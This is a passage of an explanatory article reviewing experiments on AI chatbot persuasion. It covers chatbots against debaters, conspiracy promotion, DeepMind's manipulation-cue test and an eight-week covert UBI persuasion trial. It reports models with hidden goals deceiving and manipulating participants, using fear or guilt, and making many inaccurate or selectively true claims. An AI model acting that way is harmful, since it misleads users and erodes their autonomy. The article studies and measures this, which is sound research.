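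A chatbot's persuasiveness may depend on its size, its training, its instructions or the information it has about the person. The researchers varied these factors independently and at random to separate their effects. For example, participants whose chatbot had information about their political views got much the same mix of models and instructions as those whose chatbot did not.

| What the researchers changed | Effect before the change (points) | Gain (points) |
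|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power to train the model | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Picking the most promising of several replies, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Picking the most promising of several replies, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The figure for size is a prediction from a line fitted through 17 models, the largest trained with more than 10,000 times as much computing power as the smallest. Companies train their models in different and secret ways, which could hide or exaggerate the effect of size. The researchers therefore gave a group of open models identical training in conversation, and in that group a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a 1.8-point gain in persuasiveness. Among models that companies had trained themselves, size did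 not reliably predict persuasiveness. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. The line predicts a smaller gain, 3.2 points, from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

The researchers also tried two kinds of extra training to make chatbots more persuasive. In one, they trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful earlier conversations, which added only 0.3 points, too little to distinguish from zero. In the other, they left the chatbot unchanged and trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest prediction. According to the study's preprint, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), this raised the effect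 of a small open model, Llama 3.1-8B, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 GPT-4o. For security specialists this may be the most worrying result in the study, since anyone can download a model of that size and run it on a laptop without a company's safeguards.

Personal data helped very little. The researchers gave models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also age, gender, education, party and other details. No method of personalisation added more than a point to the persuasive effect. This is evidence against the popular fear of "microtargeting", in which a campaign wins people over with messages tailored to their profiles. But even a chatbot without this data could respond to what the participant wrote, so the 0.4-point gain is what the data added to a conversation that was already partly personal. The researchers also did not tell the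 models to look for weaknesses such as grief or debt, which is the kind of personalisation ethicists fear most.

### More claims, fewer of them accurate

Each model received one of eight sets of instructions. The simplest was to be as persuasive as possible, and each of the others described a technique, such as telling stories or showing that other people agree. The instruction to present facts and evidence worked best. Appealing to the participant's moral values did worse than the simple instruction, and so did deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views at length.

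The researchers then used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Its counts agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. Instructions that produced more claims also persuaded better, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. Across all combinations of model, training and instructions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness. The correlation between claims and persuasiveness across the eight sets of instructions was 0.77, but with so few sets, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.99.

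Accuracy tended to fall as the number of claims rose. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. In a conversation of about nine minutes, someone talking to the fact-heavy version therefore received roughly 16 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones, compared with at most 8 and 2 in the same time with other instructions.

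Inaccurate claims may not make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one large model to make up information, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across the whole study, inaccurate claims had no detectable additional effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. *How do AI models persuade?*, AISI's summary for general readers, suggests that a model asked for more and more facts may run out of reliable ones and turn to weaker material.

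To estimate what a determined campaign could achieve, the researchers looked for the combinations of model, training, instructions and personal data that they expected to persuade best. These combinations moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination, and moved those who had initially disagreed by 26.1 points. The models in them made 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of these were inaccurate, even though nobody had asked for inaccurate claims. That is almost seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one on average.

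### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with people, whereas the *Science* study compared chatbots with each other. The 2026 study covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, were instructed to rely on information. Participants discussed one of ten British policy questions by text and did not learn whether their partner was a person or a machine.

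The human persuaders included members of the public, the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, competitors from world debating championships, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. To help the experts perform well, the researchers let them prepare in advance and compete for £1,000 bonuses. The debaters also had about an hour and a half of practice with real participants, while the canvassers earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week ahead.

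| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champion debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Champion debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI held to human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Professional canvassers | not given | not given | 5.9 |

The unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, and moved opinion by about 14 points; no individual human persuader did better. Among participants who later answered a follow-up survey, the AI had moved opinion by 12.9 points and the human persuaders, including laypeople, by 7.3.

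After the debaters lost to the AI, the researchers gave them a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the same AI, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at important moments. The gap narrowed from 6.0 points to 4.1. Coaching may have helped, but the two figures come from separate experiments, and the second had fewer debaters (43, compared with 56).

The researchers also slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match the debaters. Models follow length instructions only loosely, so the team reset the requested length every day with the formula ℓ = (E − pM)/(1 − p), where E is the target average, M is the AI's average so far and p is the share of planned conversations completed. With a target of 51 words, if the AI had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of conversations, the team would next request (51 − 0.4 × 60)/0.6 = 45 words. Under these limits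 the AI lost 4.2 points and did no better than the coached debaters.

The last experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI was therefore about three times as effective, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly lie between 1.5 and 11.6 pence. The AI's lead of 14.7 pence is more certain, with a range of 11.3 to 18.1.

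Most of the effect on opinions faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after one month. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers offered its participants another £1 bonus, and neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on participants' donations.

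The debaters could type only about 50 words at a time to a stranger, so they lost many of the advantages they would have on a stage. The results do not show how the canvassers would have done face to face, or how an AI would compare with a friend or doctor whom the participant already trusted. They also do not cover chatbots that people have grown attached to, as happened in AISI's month-long trial of relationship-seeking chatbots. The participants were paid to stay in the conversation, whereas *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested covert persuasion in everyday chatbot use.

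### What would count against the information explanation

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI beat the experts because it could deliver more information in the time available. When they slowed and shortened its replies, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by almost 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers detected no remaining advantage for the AI.

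This evidence is consistent with the explanation, but it does not isolate the effect of the number of claims. The restricted AI wrote less, wrote more slowly and made fewer claims, and any of these changes could have made it less persuasive. Long, instant replies might persuade by seeming authoritative or by leaving people too little time to think of objections. A better test would vary the number of claims while holding length and speed constant. If long replies with few claims persuaded just as well, the explanation would be wrong.

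*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) comes closest to such a test. The researchers had an AI argue against conspiracy theories that American participants believed, and removed possible causes of its success one at a time. The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points on a scale of 0 to 100. When the AI was told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points, which strongly supports the view that content matters. An AI told to inform people rather than persuade them did as well as the standard one.

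But another of their comparisons fits poorly with the idea that more information persuades better. When the researchers asked the AI to be brief, it used 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made 17.7 claims instead of 26.2. Belief still fell by 13.8 points, slightly more than in the standard conversation. At the *Science* study's rate of 0.3 points per claim, making 8.5 fewer claims should have made the AI about 2.6 points less persuasive, but the plausible range for the actual difference runs from 1.5 points less persuasive to 6.9 points more.

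The explanation can still be consistent with this result if each additional claim adds less than the one before. In the contest with experts, cutting the claims to about a third of their number reduced persuasion by 4.2 points. If equal proportional cuts have equal effects, removing a third of the claims would reduce it by about 1.5 points, which is at the edge of the plausible range. Alternatively, people may need only a few facts that answer their own reasons for believing something, and the rest may be padding. The first few facts may matter more for a conspiracy theory, which often rests on a specific piece of supposed evidence, than for a question about taxes or housing.

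In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask people in the UK to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of their two experiments, talking to a chatbot raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Of eight strategies, giving information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures, though it still raised the share who signed by 16.2 points. A strategy that combined all the techniques raised it by 23.7 points.

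The conditions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, although with only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, the researchers could have missed a moderate link. They suggest that information persuades people who disagree, while other techniques get existing supporters to act. If so, a developer who tests only for changes of opinion could miss a model that is unusually good at getting people to act. Information may explain much of the AI's lead over the debaters, but it may not explain the AI's lead in raising money, where it used narrower information about what a donation achieves.

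Newer models may offer another test of whether making more claims is what makes AI persuasive. For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), researchers gave a more recent model the persuasion instructions from the *Science* study and 60 of the issues used there. It made 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the earlier study. If the number of claims drives persuasion, models like this one should also be more persuasive, unless they already make so many claims that adding more has little effect.

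### Why a large effect does not show manipulation

A chatbot that moves people's views by 12 points may have corrected a mistake or caused one. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested both with the same method. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it. In three of the experiments, they allowed the AI to invent evidence. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments false.

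| AI model and instructions | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, accurate claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two experiments, the AI was about as good at misleading people as at correcting them, and the standard safeguards made little difference. Correcting people did more often produce large shifts in belief. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. But participants who heard the case for a theory rated the AI's arguments as stronger and said it gave them more new information. Asking users to rate a conversation would therefore be a poor way to detect manipulation.

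Telling the model to use only accurate arguments made it roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but almost as effective at correcting them. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory. It sometimes began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. It was also less effective when it did argue for the theory.

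Even with the instruction, the model could still do harm, because true statements can mislead. A chatbot promoting the theory that the moon landing was a hoax could point out that the flag appears to ripple and that the sky has no stars, and leave out the explanations. This would be deception even though every claim would pass a fact-check. In the first two experiments, even the conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by about 11 points on average.

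The fourth experiment used four leading models of the time with their normal safeguards. Told to argue for the theory, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. About 41% of Claude's claims in support of the theories were false, compared with 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's, so the most persuasive of the three had the lowest share of false claims. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 instead argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%, and belief fell by 14.0 points. GPT-5.2 could clearly change minds, but it differed from the other models in its low propensity to mislead, which a measure of persuasive strength alone would not have revealed.

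After the conversations that promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that the AI might have used false information, and a second AI conversation corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. It is reassuring that the effect could be reversed, but the correction came immediately and from the people responsible for the deception, either of which would seldom happen for someone misled by a chatbot at home.

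Participants were also more careful in public than in private. In the fourth experiment, they wrote imaginary social media posts before and after the conversation. When the AI argued against a theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. When the AI argued for one, that share rose by less than 9 points with every model, and none of the increases was statistically significant. This is good news for security specialists, since an operation depends on people passing a story on, but it is less comforting to ethicists because the person still holds the false belief.

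The evidence is mixed on whether people resist an AI's influence better when they know it is trying to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade made it less persuasive. In *Just the Facts*, participants who knew that the AI would try to change their minds lowered their belief by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 for the others. That difference could be due to chance, but Costello and colleagues could reliably detect only a drop in persuasion of about 6 points or more, so the two results are compatible.

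It is harder to say whether an AI that persuades by the sheer volume of its claims is manipulating anyone. People can in principle check the claims, but they have little time to do so. In the contest with experts, the AI made about 37 claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes, or one every 23 seconds, and the participant had to read them and write replies in that time. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that their partner had lied. The participants also did not know what they were talking to, and they gave their verdict as soon as the conversation ended. Few people would call an equally dense lecture manipulative, but its listeners usually know who is lecturing and can look up the facts before deciding anything.

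## Google DeepMind's test for harmful manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues measured both how often a chatbot used manipulative techniques and how far it changed people's minds, whereas the British trials measured only the second. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine studies on public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Their main finding is that the two measures aren't consistently correlated, so a model that manipulates more often may not change more minds.

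### One participant's path

Suppose Ruth, who lives in Leeds, joins the policy study through a website that pays people for small tasks. The researchers randomly assign her one of three British questions, whether the government should invest in high-speed rail between distant cities rather than in local transport. She rates her support at 40 out of 100. She then chats for at least five exchanges with an AI model that argues for high-speed rail. Afterwards she rates her support at 70. The researchers count her view as flipped because it crossed the midpoint to the model's side.

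Ruth then reads that the researchers are working with civic non-profits. She can make a commitment in principle by anonymously signing a petition for high-speed rail. Next, she can commit money by donating any part of her £3 bonus, in steps of 10%, to a campaign group called Transit Forward. If she had ended below 50, the petition and the group would have opposed the railway.

The participant then answers some questions about the chatbot and her attitude to AI. Afterward, a video and a text explain what the study was really about, and she has to take a quiz on them. Transit Forward doesn't exist. The researchers had forbidden participants to leave the browser window to stop anyone from looking it up.

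If Ruth had started at 60, she would already have been on the model's side, so the researchers would have checked whether her view became stronger. They would have counted a change only if she moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, in this case to 80 or higher. Such cut-offs discard information, because a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip but a much larger move from 10 to 45 does not.

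In the finance studies, participants believed they were testing an investment platform. They divided an imaginary £1,000, or a local equivalent, between two fictional funds, one steady and one risky. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a real bonus on their chosen split. In the health studies, participants chose between two fictional supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, one stronger and one with fewer risks. They could ask to consult a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

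### The three conditions

About a third of the participants talked with a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the railway, and instructions to use specific manipulative techniques. Another third talked with a model that had the same kind of hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and was told not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The control group turned over six on-screen cards, which together favoured one side, instead of talking with a model.

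The first condition simulates someone deliberately setting up a manipulative chatbot. The second is closer to a bank telling its chatbot to sell the longer loan and leaving the method to the model.

### How an AI judge counted manipulative cues

El-Sayed and colleagues had earlier drawn up a list of manipulative techniques. After consulting outside experts, Akbulut and colleagues chose eight of them to count as "cues":

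- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- false promises
- false urgency or scarcity
- pressure to conform
- blaming or disparaging another group
- raising doubts about the people and institutions around the user
- raising doubts about the user's own perception

A second language model checked every reply in the policy studies for these cues. Propensity is the share of replies with at least one cue, so a reply that frightens Ruth and also makes her feel guilty counts once. The check found cues in 30.3% of replies when the tested model had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. Fear, guilt and disparagement were the most common cues.

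The judge agreed with the experts' labels 94.8% of the time on clear examples. But it agreed with human raters only 57.3% of the time on a harder set, made up largely of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. The raters confirmed 69.9% of the cues it reported on that set.

Experts then labelled a small number of the hard cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.15 with the judge and −0.046 with the lay raters. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the judge's labels reflected a more stable idea of manipulation than those of lay people, but the experts hardly agreed with the judge either. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a separate study of chatbots with hidden incentives, an AI judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.57 with human ratings, which is better but still leaves much room for disagreement.

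The counts can still show large differences. The researchers also ran simulated conversations in which another language model played the participant. When the tested model was instructed only to help, the judge flagged 1.9% of its replies, so false alarms on ordinary replies can't explain most of the 8.8%. Errors matter more when researchers look for a link between cues and changes of mind in individual conversations, because random errors make such a link look weaker than it is.

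With simulated participants, the judge found cues in 64.5% of replies when the model was told to manipulate and in 22.3% when it had only a hidden goal. Both rates were more than twice those with real people. Akbulut and colleagues think simulated participants probably behave differently in conversation. A developer who relied on them could overestimate how often a model manipulates its users.

### Results for beliefs and behaviour

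The paper reports its results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. In finance, 49% of participants came to hold a stronger view with the manipulative model, a little less than three times the 17% who did with the cards. The odds ratio for the same result is 4.76. The table gives shares, calculated from the paper's counts. The shares for beliefs are based only on participants who could have changed in that way.

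| Outcome | Told to manipulate | Hidden goal only | Cards | Significant difference from cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% | Both models higher |
| Policy: view flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% | Both models higher |
| Policy: signed petition | 40% | 39% | 34% | Both models higher |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% | Neither |
| Finance: preference strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% | Both models higher |
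| Finance: preference flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% | Both models higher |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% | Neither |
| Finance: staked bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% | Both models higher |
| Health: preference strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% | Hidden goal only, lower |
| Health: preference flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% | Told to manipulate, higher |
| Health: asked for adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% | Neither |
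| Health: gave up bonus for trial | 11% | 10% | 10% | Neither |

The models changed beliefs more than behaviour. In the policy studies, talking with a model instead of reading cards raised the share of flipped views by 14 to 18 percentage points, but the share who signed a petition by only 5 to 7. In health, neither model had a detectable effect on what people did.

The clearest effect on spending came in finance, where 8 to 10 percentage points more people staked their bonus. However, the measure counts anyone who staked money on their final split, including people who had rejected the model's advice. Some participants may simply have felt more confident after a conversation about investing.

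Akbulut and colleagues rank the model as most effective in finance, less effective in policy and least effective in health. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's post for general readers, King (2026) also describes the AI as least effective on health. Health ranks last only when the model is compared with the cards. After talking with the manipulative model, 59% of eligible health participants had a stronger preference, compared with 49% in finance. Health looks resistant partly because 58% had a stronger preference with the cards alone.

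The researchers acknowledge that the health cards took the form of reviews from a focus group, which may have been more convincing than the analysts' opinions in finance or the summaries of search results in policy. They also suggest that Gemini's safeguards on health topics made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. Participants in the health studies found it less knowledgeable and more repetitive than those in the other studies did.

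The large effect in finance also has more than one possible explanation. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a conversation helped people engage with technical details better than cards could. Unfamiliarity may have contributed too, since few people feel strongly about a fund they have just heard of, whereas many already have a view on private schools or public broadcasting. It can't be the whole explanation, because the supplements were just as unfamiliar.

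### What the country comparison shows

Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. British and American participants differed significantly from each other in only five of 12, and those five concerned policy views or money.

In the policy and health studies, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their views but more likely to make commitments, either in principle or with money. American participants were more likely than British ones to strengthen their policy views and to donate. A test that measured only beliefs would therefore have been misleading about which population was more likely to act.

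These comparisons combine all three conditions, including the cards, so they don't show that Gemini was better at manipulating people in one country than in another. If Indian participants were more willing to sign petitions regardless of condition, the combined figures would differ even if the model had the same effect everywhere. To compare the model's effect, researchers would need to subtract each country's result with the cards from its results with Gemini.

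The questions also differed by country. Indian participants considered farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and the status of gig workers, while American participants considered public broadcasting, health insurance for people on low incomes and facial recognition. Only facial recognition was used in two countries, the US and the UK. Akbulut and colleagues adapted the tasks to make sense locally, which made each study more realistic but the countries harder to compare. Their advice to test a model where people will use it is still sensible, because one country's results can't substitute for another's.

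### Why propensity and efficacy can disagree

The policy studies provide the best evidence for the main finding. The model instructed to manipulate used cues in more than three times as many replies as the one given only a hidden goal, yet the two did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes. The extra cues may still have had an effect. For flipped views, the difference was about 3 percentage points, and the data are compatible with anything from a slight decrease to an increase of about 9 points.

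Across all three subjects, the instructions to manipulate made a significant difference in three of 12 comparisons, all about beliefs. The largest difference was in health, where the instructions raised the share of flipped preferences from 41% to 55%. Akbulut and colleagues had validated their judge only on policy conversations, so they didn't count cues in health or finance. The extra flips might have come from manipulative cues or from a difference in whether deception was banned, since the paper mentions the ban only for the model with a hidden goal.

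In the policy studies, people whose model appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to change their beliefs, while those whose model disparaged a group or cast doubt on other sources were more likely to. No cue was significantly linked to behaviour.

These correlations don't show what effect the cues had. A model may appeal to guilt because a person is already resisting, in which case guilt would be correlated with failure even if it helped a little. To measure each cue's effect, researchers would have to assign individual cues at random.

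*When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) did vary how a model framed its messages, using authority, urgency and social proof, and reached a different result. More intense manipulation was associated with greater susceptibility, and appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects. The two findings may be compatible, because intensity isn't the same as frequency. For example, one frightening claim about a person's health could influence them more than ten mild reproaches.

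An invented example shows how the ranking of two models can reverse. A developer tests two models, Alder and Birch, each on 500 people who oppose a policy, and gives cards to another 500.

| | Replies with a manipulative cue | People who flipped | Gain over cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 25% | 175 of 500 (35%) | 5 points |
| Birch | 5% | 225 of 500 (45%) | 15 points |
| Cards | not counted | 150 of 500 (30%) | none |

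Alder is worse by propensity and Birch by efficacy. Perhaps Alder's threats are clumsy and put people off, while Birch argues well. In that case, Birch may be a good teacher. But Birch might also mislead people by leaving out important facts, which isn't one of the eight cues. We can't tell these possibilities apart from either column, and averaging the two would hide the disagreement.

In an earlier test with 610 people in the UK, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) compared Gemini 3 Pro with its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model used manipulative cues more often, whether or not it was instructed to persuade, but was not significantly more effective. The company relied mainly on efficacy when it decided that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the manipulation threshold in its safety framework. With so few participants, however, the test could have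 missed a moderate difference in efficacy.

Many tests measure only propensity. *CogManip* (2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios and had an AI judge score their use of 15 manipulative strategies. Gemini 3.1 Pro had one of the four highest scores. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 hardly ever tried to persuade people on clearly harmful topics, while Gemini had become more likely to do so. Such tests are easy to repeat for every new model, but the DeepMind results give little reason to expect models to rank the same on how well their manipulation works. Gausen points out that an argument's effect depends on who reads it, what they already think and the context, none of which is visible in the model's reply.

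Propensity still matters where efficacy is low, since Akbulut and colleagues count even a failed attempt as process harm. Detecting cues may also help protect people during a conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a chatbot moved people 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards its hidden aim. When participants saw notices pointing out its manipulative tactics as they chatted, the shift was only 3.3 points. The notices may have worked by making people distrust the chatbot altogether, which would be a reasonable response to a chatbot that is trying to mislead them.

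### What the cards can serve as a baseline for

Because the cards also favoured one side, the test shows what a conversation adds beyond slanted reading, but not how much of the effect comes from manipulation. A conversation differs from six cards in length, in letting people ask questions and perhaps in how enjoyable it is. A model that explained both funds fairly might also have changed many people's minds. Sabour and colleagues could estimate the effect of a fair model in their experiment on hidden aims because they included a neutral agent. Akbulut and colleagues included a merely helpful model in their simulations but not in their human studies.

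Comparing the model with the cards doesn't show the model's total effect either, because the cards were persuasive themselves. In health, the model with only a hidden goal strengthened fewer preferences than the cards did. It may still have strengthened more than no information would have, but testing that would have required a group that read nothing.

The comparison between the two models is more informative about manipulation than the comparison with the cards, because it holds the chat format constant and changes the instructions. It usually showed no significant difference, so most of the effects in the table are evidence that a chatbot with a goal can persuade, and only a few are evidence that telling it to manipulate makes it more persuasive.

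### How to study harm without causing it

Researchers can't ethically manipulate volunteers into losing their savings or taking a dangerous drug to find out whether an AI could do it. Akbulut and colleagues cite the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of principles for research on human subjects. A committee within Google DeepMind, chaired by outside academics, supervised their studies. The researchers kept the stakes low and afterwards told participants what was made up.

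As a result, many of the outcomes they count as proxies for harm aren't harmful. A person who comes to support high-speed rail has not obviously been harmed. In finance, the model argued for the steady fund with some participants and the risky one with others, and moving money into the steady fund may be wise. The efficacy score measures whether people moved in a direction someone else had chosen. Sabour and colleagues' experiment came closer to measuring harm because it included deliberately harmful options, although those choices were imaginary too.

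Akbulut and colleagues reply that they wanted to detect harms too small to meet European law's threshold of "significant harm", because a small loss for each person can add up to a large one for society. They add that participants believed real money was at stake, which makes their choices more informative than opinions alone, and that the count of manipulative cues doesn't depend on anyone being harmed.

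These are good reasons to run the test, but they don't show that its results apply when the stakes are high. The test could overstate the risk, since people might guard their life savings much more carefully than a £1 bonus. It could also understate the risk, since someone frightened by a real diagnosis might be easier to manipulate than a volunteer choosing an invented sleeping tablet.

Using paid participants has similarly mixed effects. Participants had to complete five exchanges, whereas an annoyed user can close the app. They also couldn't check a claim elsewhere, as a careful user might. But they used the chatbot only once and had no reason to be attached to it. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study companionship, romance, mental health or highly personalised attempts to exploit vulnerable people. They also left out groups, audio and video, and the use of AI to write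 material for influence campaigns, which many security specialists worry about most.

King calls the method a way to measure manipulation "in the real world", but the same post warns that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The company is looking for ethical ways to test manipulation on more serious topics, such as deeply held personal beliefs, and plans to study images, sound, video and AI agents.

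Researchers could raise the stakes without hurting anyone by testing whether a model can persuade people to do something good for them, such as giving up smoking. But helping and harming may require different abilities. For example, Costello and colleagues' rule to use only accurate claims mostly weakened a model's ability to mislead. A model that excelled at getting smokers to quit might therefore be poor at talking patients out of treatment, or the reverse.

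## Eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot

The volunteers in the British and Google DeepMind trials had agreed to discuss whatever subject the researchers gave them. People who use a chatbot at home choose their own subjects, and they rarely choose politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, published in November 2026, the political scientists Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested how much a chatbot with a hidden political aim could change people's views under those conditions. It changed them very little, while a single open argument with a chatbot had about ten times the effect.

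### A chatbot with a confidential instruction

The researchers built an assistant, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants could import their preferences from the chatbot they normally used. Everyone used an ordinary version for the first four weeks, and their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks.

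For the 1,422 people in the covert group, the assistant was confidentially instructed to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. The assistant had no such instruction for the 1,106 people in the control group or the other 632 participants. At the end of the eight weeks, a chatbot in the final survey openly argued about UBI with only the 632.

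The covert assistant was allowed to mention UBI only where it fitted naturally, in a sentence or two and at most once per conversation. Suppose a woman who opposes UBI asks for help with a cover letter after her warehouse brings in robots. The assistant might draft the letter, then tell her that some people favour a guaranteed monthly payment, partly because it would give workers like her time to retrain.

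Velez and colleagues chose UBI because they expected it to be an easy case. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, and it is relevant to everyday questions about work and money. AI companies also have a plausible motive to promote it. OpenResearch, a non-profit chaired by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has studied UBI as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

### How often the subject came up

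Participants earned $4 for every week they had at least ten conversations. The covert group had 92,308 conversations, about 65 per person, and the assistant mentioned UBI in about 3.4% of them.

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the subject of UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. They therefore added an economic news story to every participant's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen at least one mention. People averaged about 2.2 of these conversations each, and the assistant clearly argued its assigned side in only about 1.2 of them. It slipped in arguments for UBI more easily than arguments against it, which it often began by describing the policy's benefits.

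Other political subjects would have offered fewer chances to persuade users. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems.

These percentages can make political conversations seem rarer than they are. Someone may have dozens of conversations with the chatbot, and only one has to be about politics for it to have a chance to influence them. About 0.7% of all conversations during the eight weeks concerned the 2026 midterm elections, which is 1,501 conversations among 3,160 participants. If these were spread evenly, nearly half the participants would have had one, though a few enthusiasts may account for most of them.

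### The size of the effects and their uncertainty

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on views, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Plausible range | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for paying $1,500 a month, in the direction argued | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
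| Plausible range | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert effect was only just statistically significant. The researchers had preregistered a one-sided test, which checks only for movement in the intended direction. A two-sided test would have put the result right at the usual threshold, so the data are compatible with no effect or with one twice as large as the estimate. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect and showed no sign of a gradual build-up.

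Drop-out probably doesn't explain the results, since 81% of each group answered the final survey. Much stronger self-selection occurred before the experiment began, when the researchers emailed 4.97 million voters and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. Among participants in the experiment, 52% were registered Democrats, compared with 39% of all voters on the three states' registers, and participants were also more likely to have voted in 2024. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, but people willing to spend three months with an unfamiliar chatbot may not react as other voters would.

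The tenfold gap also depends on when the researchers measured each effect. They measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas some people in the covert group had last seen an argument about UBI weeks earlier. A second survey four weeks later would have shown how much of the open conversation's effect lasted, but the researchers cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. In the British study in *Science*, about two-fifths of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect faded as fast, it would fall to about 0.14 standard deviations, four times the covert effect instead of ten.

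### The arithmetic of exposure

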